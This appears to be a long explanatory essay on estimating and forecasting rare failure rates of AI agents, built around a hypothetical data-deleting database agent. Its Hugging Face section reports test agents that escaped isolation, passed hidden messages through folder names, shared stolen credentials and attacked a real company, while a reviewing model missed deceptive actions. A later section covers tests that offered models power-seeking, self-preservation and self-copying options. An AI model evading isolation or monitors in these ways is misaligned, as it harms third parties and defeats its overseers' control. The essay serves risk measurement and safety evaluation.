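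### More tasks or more runs per task?

The table shows how the 95% upper bound after 10,000 clean runs depends on the way the company divides them.

| Division of 10,000 runs | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks, once each | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 tasks, 10 times each | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.30% |
| 100 tasks, 100 times each | 0.06% | 0.92% | 3.0% |

If the aim is to bound the average rate across all the work the agent will do, running new tasks is never worse than repeating old ones, and with one run per task the calculation doesn't depend on ρ. Repeating the same 100 tasks cannot raise the effective sample size above 100/ρ, which is 333 when ρ = 0.3. Ten runs of each task give an effective sample size of 270, and the next 9,000 runs add only 56.

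New tasks may cost much more than new runs, though, because someone has to write them and set up a database for each. If a task costs c times as much as a run, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from about

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

runs per task. With c = 50 and ρ = 0.3 this is about 11.

Running the same task a hundred times gives a useful estimate of how often that task fails. This matters if thousands of customers will send nearly the same request, or if engineers want to know whether they have fixed an intermittent fault. Running a hundred tasks once each cannot show which of them are unreliable.

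### What repeated sampling has found

Broadwater's experiment, described earlier, took the second approach. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, since the models, sampling schedule and calibration figures all match, although the number of prompts is about 90 in one version and about 225 in the other. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

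The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark with risk categories taken from regulations and company policies. Broadwater drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and compared the results with a conventional test of three responses at temperature 0.

In the three-response test, the average failure rate was 14.4%. Three of the models failed between 7% and 11% of the time, and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the pairs of prompt and model. If every response had failed independently with probability 14.4%, about 63% of pairs would have had no failures. The failures were evidently concentrated in a minority of prompts. A simple beta model fitted to the 14.4% and 81.7% figures gives a ρ of about 0.8. At that value, the 9,000 responses per model at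 temperature 0 carry as much information about the average failure rate as roughly 110 independent runs.

Single responses had missed prompts that fail intermittently. For every model, the share of prompts with no failure was lower after repeated sampling than after three responses, and on some prompts a model switched between refusing and complying even though nothing had changed. One response to each prompt still gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the average failure rate over those prompts, so Broadwater's claim that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate does not follow. In the longer version of the paper, Broadwater acknowledges that this average was already above zero with one response per prompt.

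The most striking comparison in the longer version has a similar problem. GPT-OSS and Gemma scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 in the three-response test, yet Gemma failed 2.5 times as often under repeated sampling. The score gives half credit when a model neither refuses nor causes harm, while the failure rate counts this as a full failure. But even with half credit, Gemma's labels from repeated sampling would give a score of only about 0.88. Extra responses per prompt cannot explain a gap as large as that between 0.978 and 0.88, so presumably the grading differed in some other way too.

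According to Broadwater, the estimates settle after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. But they measure the failure rate only for the chosen prompts, which can be far from the rate for other prompts. Fifty responses to each of 225 prompts would have cost about $0.95 per model. The same money would buy one response to each of 11,250 prompts, but someone would have to write the additional prompts.

To compare temperatures, Broadwater computed intervals with a bootstrap over prompts, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random from the test set and recalculates the failure rate. Each prompt's responses stay together, so the interval reflects their dependence without requiring a choice of ρ. The bootstrap is no use after a test with no failures, because every redrawn set also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero.

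Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests models repeatedly on easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes it as 544 elementary prompts that models should answer correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) dates its release to November 2026 and puts the top score at 92.4%.

### Failures that the grader misses

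A grader's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of true failures it flags. If the grader catches half of all deletions, the rate of flagged deletions is p/2. A test of n independent runs with no flags bounds p/2 at 3/n, so the bound on p is 6/n. In general, the bound on p is 3/(sn), which is 6 in 10,000 for 10,000 runs at s = 0.5.

The grader's sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the company gives the grader 20 transcripts of known deletions and it flags 10. The 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is then about 30%, and using this value raises the bound on p to about 10 in 10,000. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

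When tasks are run repeatedly, the effect of missed failures depends on whether the misses are random or concentrated in particular tasks. In the example of 100 tasks run 100 times each with ρ = 0.3, the bound stays near 0.9% if the grader misses half of the deletions at random, because a task that fails in 30 of its 100 runs still produces about 15 flags. But the bound doubles to 1.8% if the grader misses every deletion on half of the failing tasks, for example because it cannot recognise a table that the agent has deleted and recreated empty. Running the same tasks more times would not reveal these failures.

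Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a blind spot in an automatic check on a food-ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, which by the rule of three would bound the share of defective conversations at 3%. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The grading model had detected many such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms an order. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so 113 of the 114 were recorded under "brand voice". The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores. It depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A bound therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole process from the transcript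 to the final count. The evidence comes from one agent, tested by authors at one company on conversations chosen to overrepresent difficult cases, so the figures may not carry over to other systems.

### False flags and the Rogan-Gladen correction

A grader's *specificity* is the share of harmless runs that it leaves unflagged. A grader with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the company tests a million runs. The test will produce about 10 true failures and 1,000 false flags. Even if the grader catches all 10 failures, the share of runs it flags is about 100 times the true failure rate.

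In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. Let f be the false-flag rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The expected share of flagged runs, g, is

g = sp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (g − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models used as graders, with s and f estimated from runs that people have also labelled. The correction works well for common failures. If a grader flags 12% of runs, catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.65, or about 10.8%. The labelled runs need not contain failures in the same proportion as the test, so the company can include many known deletions. But this requires that the grader's chance of error depends only on whether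 the run truly failed.

At low failure rates, g and f are almost equal, so a small error in f can be much larger than the difference between them. In the million-run example, g is 0.101% and f is 0.1%. If people check 10,000 harmless runs to measure f, they should expect about 10 false flags but could easily get 7 or 13. Seven false flags would make the corrected failure rate 31 times the true one, and 13 would make it negative.

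The variance formula from Lee and colleagues shows what it would take to fix this. Writing h₀ and h₁ for the numbers of harmless and failed runs that people have labelled, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/h₀ + p² s(1 − s)/h₁] / (s − f)²

When p is tiny, the last term in the brackets nearly vanishes but the middle one remains. People would have to label about 10 million harmless runs to make the uncertainty from the middle term alone as small as the failure rate. Even if the company knew f exactly, the number of false flags in a million runs would typically vary by about 32 either way, which is about three times the number of real failures.

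Published corrections have failed even for errors much more common than the rare failures considered here. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the method to correct rates of made-up titles in recommendations. For one film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were negative because the specificity estimate rested on three labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader with 96.8% specificity and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the grader flagged fewer than 3.2% of cases, so those zeros are not evidence that the true rate is low.

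Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, suggests checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting a corrected figure. The figure's variance grows as 1/J², so the correction is unstable when J is small. J can also change with the model under test. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5, so a developer should not assume that a grader's error rates on an old model apply to a new one. Even a high J is not sufficient when failures are rare, as in the million-run example, where J is 0.999.

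### What human review can repair

For rare failures, having people read every flagged run is usually better than subtracting an estimated number of false flags. The million-run test would produce about 1,010 flags, which would take about 84 hours to read at five minutes each. If the readers judge correctly, they will confirm only the 10 real deletions, and f no longer affects the count. The company can then compute the Clopper-Pearson bound from the confirmed count and divide it by the grader's sensitivity.

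That division is still necessary because reviewing the flags doesn't reveal failures that the grader missed. If the grader caught only half of the deletions, the readers would confirm 5 and never see the other 5. The same limit applies to the AISI sabotage tests, where the researchers who reviewed the grading model's flags would not have seen any sabotage it overlooked.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs is unlikely to find deletions that the grader missed. If there are 5 among a million runs, a sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of containing any. The company can instead mix known deletions into the transcripts and count how many the grader flags, although this measures the grader's sensitivity only to the kinds of deletion that someone thought to include.

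Human readers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, including 8 that the first had also marked. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one reader had overlooked a real defect. To detect deleted data, comparing the database with a copy made before the run is probably more reliable than reading the transcript.

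## How many incidents does a low rate imply in wide use?

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1 million runs a day, the expected number of incidents, Np, is 100 deletions a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

At that rate the first deletion comes after about 14 minutes on average, and a whole day without one is practically impossible.

The figure of 100 is only as accurate as the estimate of p. One failure in 10,000 test runs gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 2.5 to 557 deletions a day. If the test had found no failures, the 95% upper bound would still be about 300 a day. These limits apply to the daily average and assume that the failure rate is the same in use as in the test. The count on any one day also varies by chance, typically by about 10 either way if the average is 100 and the runs are independent.

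The table gives the expected number of incidents for a range of rates and, in brackets, the chance of at least one incident where that chance is below 99%.

| Failure rate | 10,000 runs (the test) | 1 million runs (a day) | 30 million runs (a month) | 365 million runs (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 365,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 (63%) | 100 | 3,000 | 36,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 (10%) | 10 | 300 | 3,650 |
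| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 (1%) | 1 (63%) | 30 | 365 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.1 (10%) | 3 (95%) | 37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.3 (26%) | 3.7 (97%) |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 (0.001%) | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.03 (3%) | 0.37 (31%) |

Even the rate in the bottom row of the table would produce failures at a large enough scale. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, a failure probability of one in a billion can still produce many failures. If a billion users each started ten runs a day, we would expect about ten failures a day.

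### Predicting the next runs directly

The company can also predict its next runs without first settling on a value for p. Suppose it starts from a uniform prior and sees n clean runs. The chance that the next N runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N, averaged over the posterior distribution of p:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N · (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

When N equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 10,000 clean test runs, the next 10,000 runs, or about 14 minutes of use, have an even chance of all being clean. The chance of no failures stays above 95% for only about the first 526 runs, which take 45 seconds. For a 95% chance of a clean first day, the company would need about 19 million clean test runs, 19 times the number of runs in that day.

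The Jeffreys prior gives approximately √(n/(n + N)), which is more optimistic. A prior that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude is more optimistic still.

| Prior, after 10,000 clean runs | Next 10,000 runs clean | Next 1 million runs clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 10% |
| Equal weight per order of magnitude, from 1 in a billion upwards | 94% | 58% |

The right-hand column shows that, after a clean test of this size, the chance the company should assign to a clean day of use depends almost entirely on what it believed before testing. The deletion the company saw makes the outlook worse. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next 10,000 runs are clean is 25% after one failure in 10,000 runs, compared with 50% after none.

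### When runs fail together

If the failure rate p is 1 in a million, there will be one incident per million runs on average. This holds even if the runs influence each other, because the expected number of incidents is always the sum of the failure probabilities of all the runs. The only condition is that p is the average failure rate over the runs that actually take place.

The chance of at least one failure, unlike the expected number of failures, depends on how failures cluster. Take a million runs with a failure rate of 1 in a million. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Suppose instead that the runs come in batches of 1,000 that share some condition, such as the same software update, and that either every run in a batch fails or none does. There are 1,000 batches, each with a 1 in a million chance of failing, so the chance of any failure is about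 0.1%. The expected number of failures is still one, because a batch that fails produces 1,000 failures.

If the database agent's deletions were clustered in the same way, at its rate of 1 in 10,000, about 90% of days would have no deletions and each of the others would usually have 1,000. The average would still be 100 a day. A company that released this agent would have a roughly even chance of seeing no deletions in the first week, and might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that its test had overestimated the rate.

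Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives limits that hold for any pattern of dependence between failures. If each of N agents fails with probability F, the chance that at least one fails lies between F and NF (or 1, if NF is larger). For the million runs, the chance ranges from 1 in a million, if they all fail together or not at all, to certainty, if exactly one always fails. Bouke also warns that cutting off communication between agents does not make them independent, because they may still share a model, an environment or a difficult type of task. Broadwater adds faults in the service that delivers the model's responses as another source of dependence, and accepts that such dependence may make uncertainty estimates based on independence too optimistic.

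Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when many runs fail together because they share a trigger, a flaw or a channel of communication.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, based its investigation on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

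OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the 700 failures were not independent. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (METR does not give the exact number), 3.5% of them took part.

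The agents shared a trigger, because many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board. Bouke calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

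All of the agents could also reach the same internal store of software packages, Artifactory, which did not keep different users' activity apart. Agents left messages there in folder names and exploited a vulnerability in it to reach the internet. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others to use. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

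The events that followed are hard to reconcile with independent runs. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were participating when one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and participation then rose rapidly to more than 90%. A large fraction of the agents also stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down.

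A message board can change the failure rate itself, whereas the batches in the earlier calculation changed only how failures clustered. METR judges that the agents together reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test of properly isolated agents would probably have found a lower rate of successful attacks, and multiplying that rate by tens of thousands would have underestimated the expected number. The database company's estimate could be too low for the same reason if its agents all read and write one shared file of notes. One mistaken note that a live table is a test copy could mislead agents in thousands of runs.

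The attack took place during testing, so its 700 failures are not incidents in real use, although the damage reached a real company. The count also depends on the unit, because the 700 failed runs amounted to one intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Retries

People often run a task again when it does not work. If the company counts tasks and ignores the repeats, it underestimates N. The larger problem is usually that the repeats are concentrated on difficult tasks, where the agent may be much more likely to do harm.

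Suppose 1% of tasks are impossible, perhaps because a password has expired. The agent deletes data in 1 of 100 runs on these tasks and never on the others. With one run per task, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000 and the company sees 100 deletions a day. Now suppose customers try each impossible task up to ten times, stopping early only if data disappears. Runs increase by less than 9%, but deletions rise to about 956 a day. The test gave the correct rate for first attempts, but the rate across all runs is nearly nine times higher.

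Bouke treats such a sequence as a competition between several ways of ending. Let e be the chance that an attempt ends in the failure, and h the chance that it ends the sequence in any way, including success or a safe stop. If both stay constant, the chance of a failure within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)^K]

In the example so far, only a deletion ends the attempts on an impossible task, so e and h are both 0.01 and F(10) is 9.6%. Suppose that in one attempt out of five the agent instead tells the customer the task is impossible, and the customer gives up. Then h is 0.21, F(10) falls to 4.3%, and the company sees about 431 deletions a day. With unlimited attempts, the chance of an eventual deletion on an impossible task is 4.8% with these safe stops and 100% without them. How often an agent gives up can therefore matter as much as its failure rate per attempt.

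A single long run can contain many retries. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing participation of about zero at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort and about 7% at the highest. The failure rate measured in short test runs may therefore be much lower than the rate for an agent that customers leave working for days.

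Attackers also keep trying after ten attempts. When one of them finds an instruction that works, others can copy it, and the system then fails on their attempts as often as that instruction succeeds. The company can no longer learn much about these attacks from the average failure rate across everything testers tried.

### Fixes and growing use

The company would presumably stop or change the agent after the first deletion. It should expect about four more deletions if it takes the agent offline within an hour, and 700 if it takes a week to notice. The expected number of incidents then depends on how many runs occur before the company intervenes, so faster detection reduces it just as a lower failure rate does. In the Hugging Face case, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

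The old failure rate no longer applies after a fix. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a developer can often deal with the kinds of failure it has seen, and that the next concern is the probability of a kind it has not seen. The classic Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this probability by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of runs.

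Suppose the agent's first million runs produce 100 deletions. One fault caused 60 of them, another caused 25, and the remaining 15 each had a different cause. The company repairs all 17 faults perfectly. The estimated rate of deletions from causes not yet seen is 15 in a million, so the company should expect about 15 deletions a day instead of 100. The original test found one deletion in 10,000 runs, so the same estimator puts the rate of deletions from unseen causes at 1 in 10,000. Even after the company fixes the one known fault, the estimated deletion rate is still 1 in 10,000. An estimate based on a single observation is very noisy, but the company can't claim that its repair has brought the rate close to zero.

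Li and colleagues prove that the probability of an unseen kind of failure can only fall as testing reveals more kinds. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks and the system's behaviour stay the same, so it no longer applies if a fix creates a new fault. They also suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have stopped it. By that standard, OpenAI met a new kind of failure within days of a repair. After its agents overloaded the package store on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerability they had used and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased their messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

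Growing use, by contrast, makes an incident more likely. Suppose the company starts at 1 million runs a day and that number doubles every three months. Over the first year it will handle about 2 billion runs, compared with 365 million without growth. For a failure that occurs in 1 in a billion runs, the chance of at least one incident that year rises from 31% to 86%.

Wider use alone can raise the number of incidents, so a growing count of public reports does not show that agents are getting worse. Dividing incidents by runs would give a rate, but public records rarely include the number of runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026 and states that they do not support estimates of failure rates.

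### From a failure to actual harm

The estimate of 100 deletions a day assumes that no production safeguard stops the agent's commands. Bouke splits the chance of a harmful action into the chance that the agent attempts it and the chance that the environment allows it. The rates of attempted and completed actions can differ widely. In one study that Bouke re-examined, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another, a model made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3.

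Block rates are easy to misread because a blocked attempt does not necessarily end the run. Suppose a permission check stops 90% of destructive commands. If the agent tries ten different ones, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%.

Some incidents also cause much wider damage than others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a 2026 economics paper, models several firms that depend on the same software service. If incidents arrive independently at random and each has a probability s of disrupting the service for everyone, the number of such disruptions has a Poisson distribution with mean sNp. In the paper's model, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−sNp). If the company has 100 deletions a day and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking down a service that many customers share, the chance of a general outage is about 10%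 each day and about 63% over ten days.

Developers usually rely on more than one safeguard. Suppose the company adds an automatic reviewer that catches 90% of destructive commands and a human approver who also catches 90%. It is natural to conclude that together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, which would reduce 100 deletions a day to one. But the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(reviewer misses) × P(approver misses, given that the reviewer missed)

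The second factor equals the approver's ordinary miss rate of 10% only if the two safeguards miss independently. The factor is higher if both tend to overlook the same commands, such as a harmless-looking script that deletes a table in its last line. If the approver misses half of what the reviewer missed, five deletions a day get through. If it misses everything the reviewer missed, ten get through, the same number as without the approver.

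Such overlap is quite likely when one AI model reviews another. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, in which other copies of the same model had taken part. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive, but the review did not make clear that it was either.

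OpenAI concluded from the attack that each security goal needs several independent, overlapping controls. It also reported preliminary results for safeguards in its products. The system prompt and surrounding software of its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. Multiplying these two effects would be a mistake without further evidence, because the reviewer examined runs from the original incident, and the few runs that still go wrong under the production prompt may be harder to recognise.

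Detection also prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in the ExploitGym test that were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A calculation that counted this alert as a successful detection would have overstated the harm that the safeguard prevented.

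The company can measure the combined miss rate directly by sending staged deletions through both safeguards and counting how many take effect. If each safeguard misses 10 of 100 staged deletions, and the misses are independent, about one deletion should get past both. If four do, that would suggest that when the agent attempts 100 deletions a day, about four will get through instead of one. Even if none do, the 95% upper bound on the combined miss rate would be about 3%, which still allows three deletions a day.

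## Can failures that never appeared in testing be forecast?

The database agent might complete one task safely every time and delete data in 1 of 50 runs on another. If the company runs each task once, both will probably look clean. If it runs each task many times, it can tell them apart by estimating each one's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues use such estimates to forecast failures across far more inputs than they tested. They compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Other researchers have mostly tried to estimate rare probabilities directly. In its list of recent methods, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites only Jones and colleagues for extrapolation.

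### Fitting a line to the riskiest tasks

Suppose the company draws 1,000 tasks at random from its customers' work and runs each one 100 times. The share of runs that delete data is an estimate of the task's elicitation probability, x. The company converts each x to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln x)

Riskier tasks have higher scores. The score can take any value, and each value corresponds to a probability no greater than 1, so a straight line through the scores never predicts an impossible probability.

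The company then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. With 1,000 tasks, it assumes that 1 task in 1,001 would score above the highest and 10 in 1,001 above the tenth highest. Writing S(ψ) for the share of all tasks that score above ψ, it fits a line to these ten points by least squares:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the score that only one task in n exceeds, it sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

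ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the tenth-highest task has an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the highest has 0.05, so the top 1% of tasks reach 0.01 and the top 0.1% reach 0.05. For simplicity, the table uses a line through only these two points.

| Share of tasks | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
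| Top 0.1% | −1.10 | 0.05 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | −0.67 | 0.14 (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | −0.24 | 0.28 (forecast) |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.19 | 0.44 (forecast) |

The score rises by 0.43 each time the tasks become ten times rarer. Although the company has tested only 1,000 tasks, it can predict that the worst of 100,000 would cause data loss in roughly 28% of runs.

We expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Engineers use it to estimate the height of rare floods from short records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, after rescaling, follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above ψ falls by a constant factor with each unit increase in ψ, so ln S plotted against ψ is a straight line.

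Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this distribution by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of a model's error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar pattern. This analogy is fairly weak support, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

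### What the line can forecast

Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk. One is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. In the example, it is about 0.28 for 100,000 tasks and 0.44 for a million.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at one half, the line gives about 1 task in 2.5 million. Engineers can use this figure to estimate how often they will meet a task that fails reliably enough to reproduce.

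The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the system runs each of n inputs once:

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary inputs and the fitted line for rarer ones. In the example, the riskiest 1% of tasks alone would cause about 2.6 deletions per 10,000 runs. One pass through the 1,000 test tasks could easily have shown no deletion. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one deletion is at least 93%, and over a day the company should expect at least 260 deletions. Even the riskiest task that day would probably finish safely more than half the time.

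### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by simulating deployments small enough to measure. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. The prompts were intended to draw out hazardous information. The researchers made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the result from the worst prompt in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them.

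For most of this work, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would give one particular answer, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling. The database company cannot use this method, because its agent can delete data through many different sequences of commands.

The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so infers the extremes largely from ordinary prompts. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer too confident.

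Jones and colleagues report average errors on a logarithmic scale. The next table converts these errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
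| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The typical error, a factor of 47, seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. But a company that multiplies a forecast by millions of runs needs its relative error to be small.

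The behaviour-frequency forecasts are closer to what a developer would want, because Jones and colleagues made them only when no prompt in the evaluation set had crossed the threshold. Averaging forecasts from many random evaluation sets reduced the typical error from 6 to about 2.4, but a developer would usually have only one set.

They also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, this time using repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 when assuming that no prompt in deployment would be worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. In cases where the highest elicitation probability rose from below one half in evaluation to above one half in the simulated deployment, they correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

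Sampling adds another error. Suppose all 1,000 database tasks have the same 1% chance of deletion. After 100 runs of each, about 18 tasks will show four or more deletions by chance, so the ten highest will appear to have probabilities of at least 4%. The company would fit a line to noise and forecast a dangerous tail that does not exist. To avoid this, it could rerun the apparent worst tasks and estimate their probabilities from the new results alone. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by sampling less from inputs that are unlikely to be among the ten highest, or by using importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has since used importance sampling to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a single input from 500 samples.

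### Misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for assistants in 21 fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions under these instructions. Forty-one questions offered a power-seeking option, 33 offered an option that would keep the model running, and 33 offered an option to copy itself or important information elsewhere. The researchers wanted to forecast how strongly the worst system prompt would push the model towards the bad option.

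The average absolute error in that probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when a forecast was most needed, which was when no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad option more likely than the good one. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. On measures that combined ten questions, the two methods performed about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were synthetic and that a model's answers to them may not match what it does in open-ended work.

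The method can also help red teams choose between a cheap model that writes many prompts and an expensive one that writes fewer but better prompts. Choosing by forecast gave the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In this experiment the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

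All the models date from 2024, and the experiments involved single answers rather than long tasks. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, but attackers can break that assumption by adapting to the model. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and expect the method to extend to much larger deployments, but they did not test this. For the database company, going from 1,000 tasks to the million it runs in a day is already a factor of 1,000, and a year's work is 365 times larger than that.

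### Why the forecast can be wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors come from. They define the error as the forecast score minus the highest score in the deployment set, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Apart from a small remainder in well-behaved cases, it is

error = T + C − G

T is the *rank term*, which comes from not knowing how rare the test inputs are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 tasks as a one-in-1,001 task, but it might be one in 500 or one in 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, tasks are on average rarer than the method assumes, particularly the highest task. The fitted line therefore rises too quickly as tasks become rarer, and the forecast tends to be too high.

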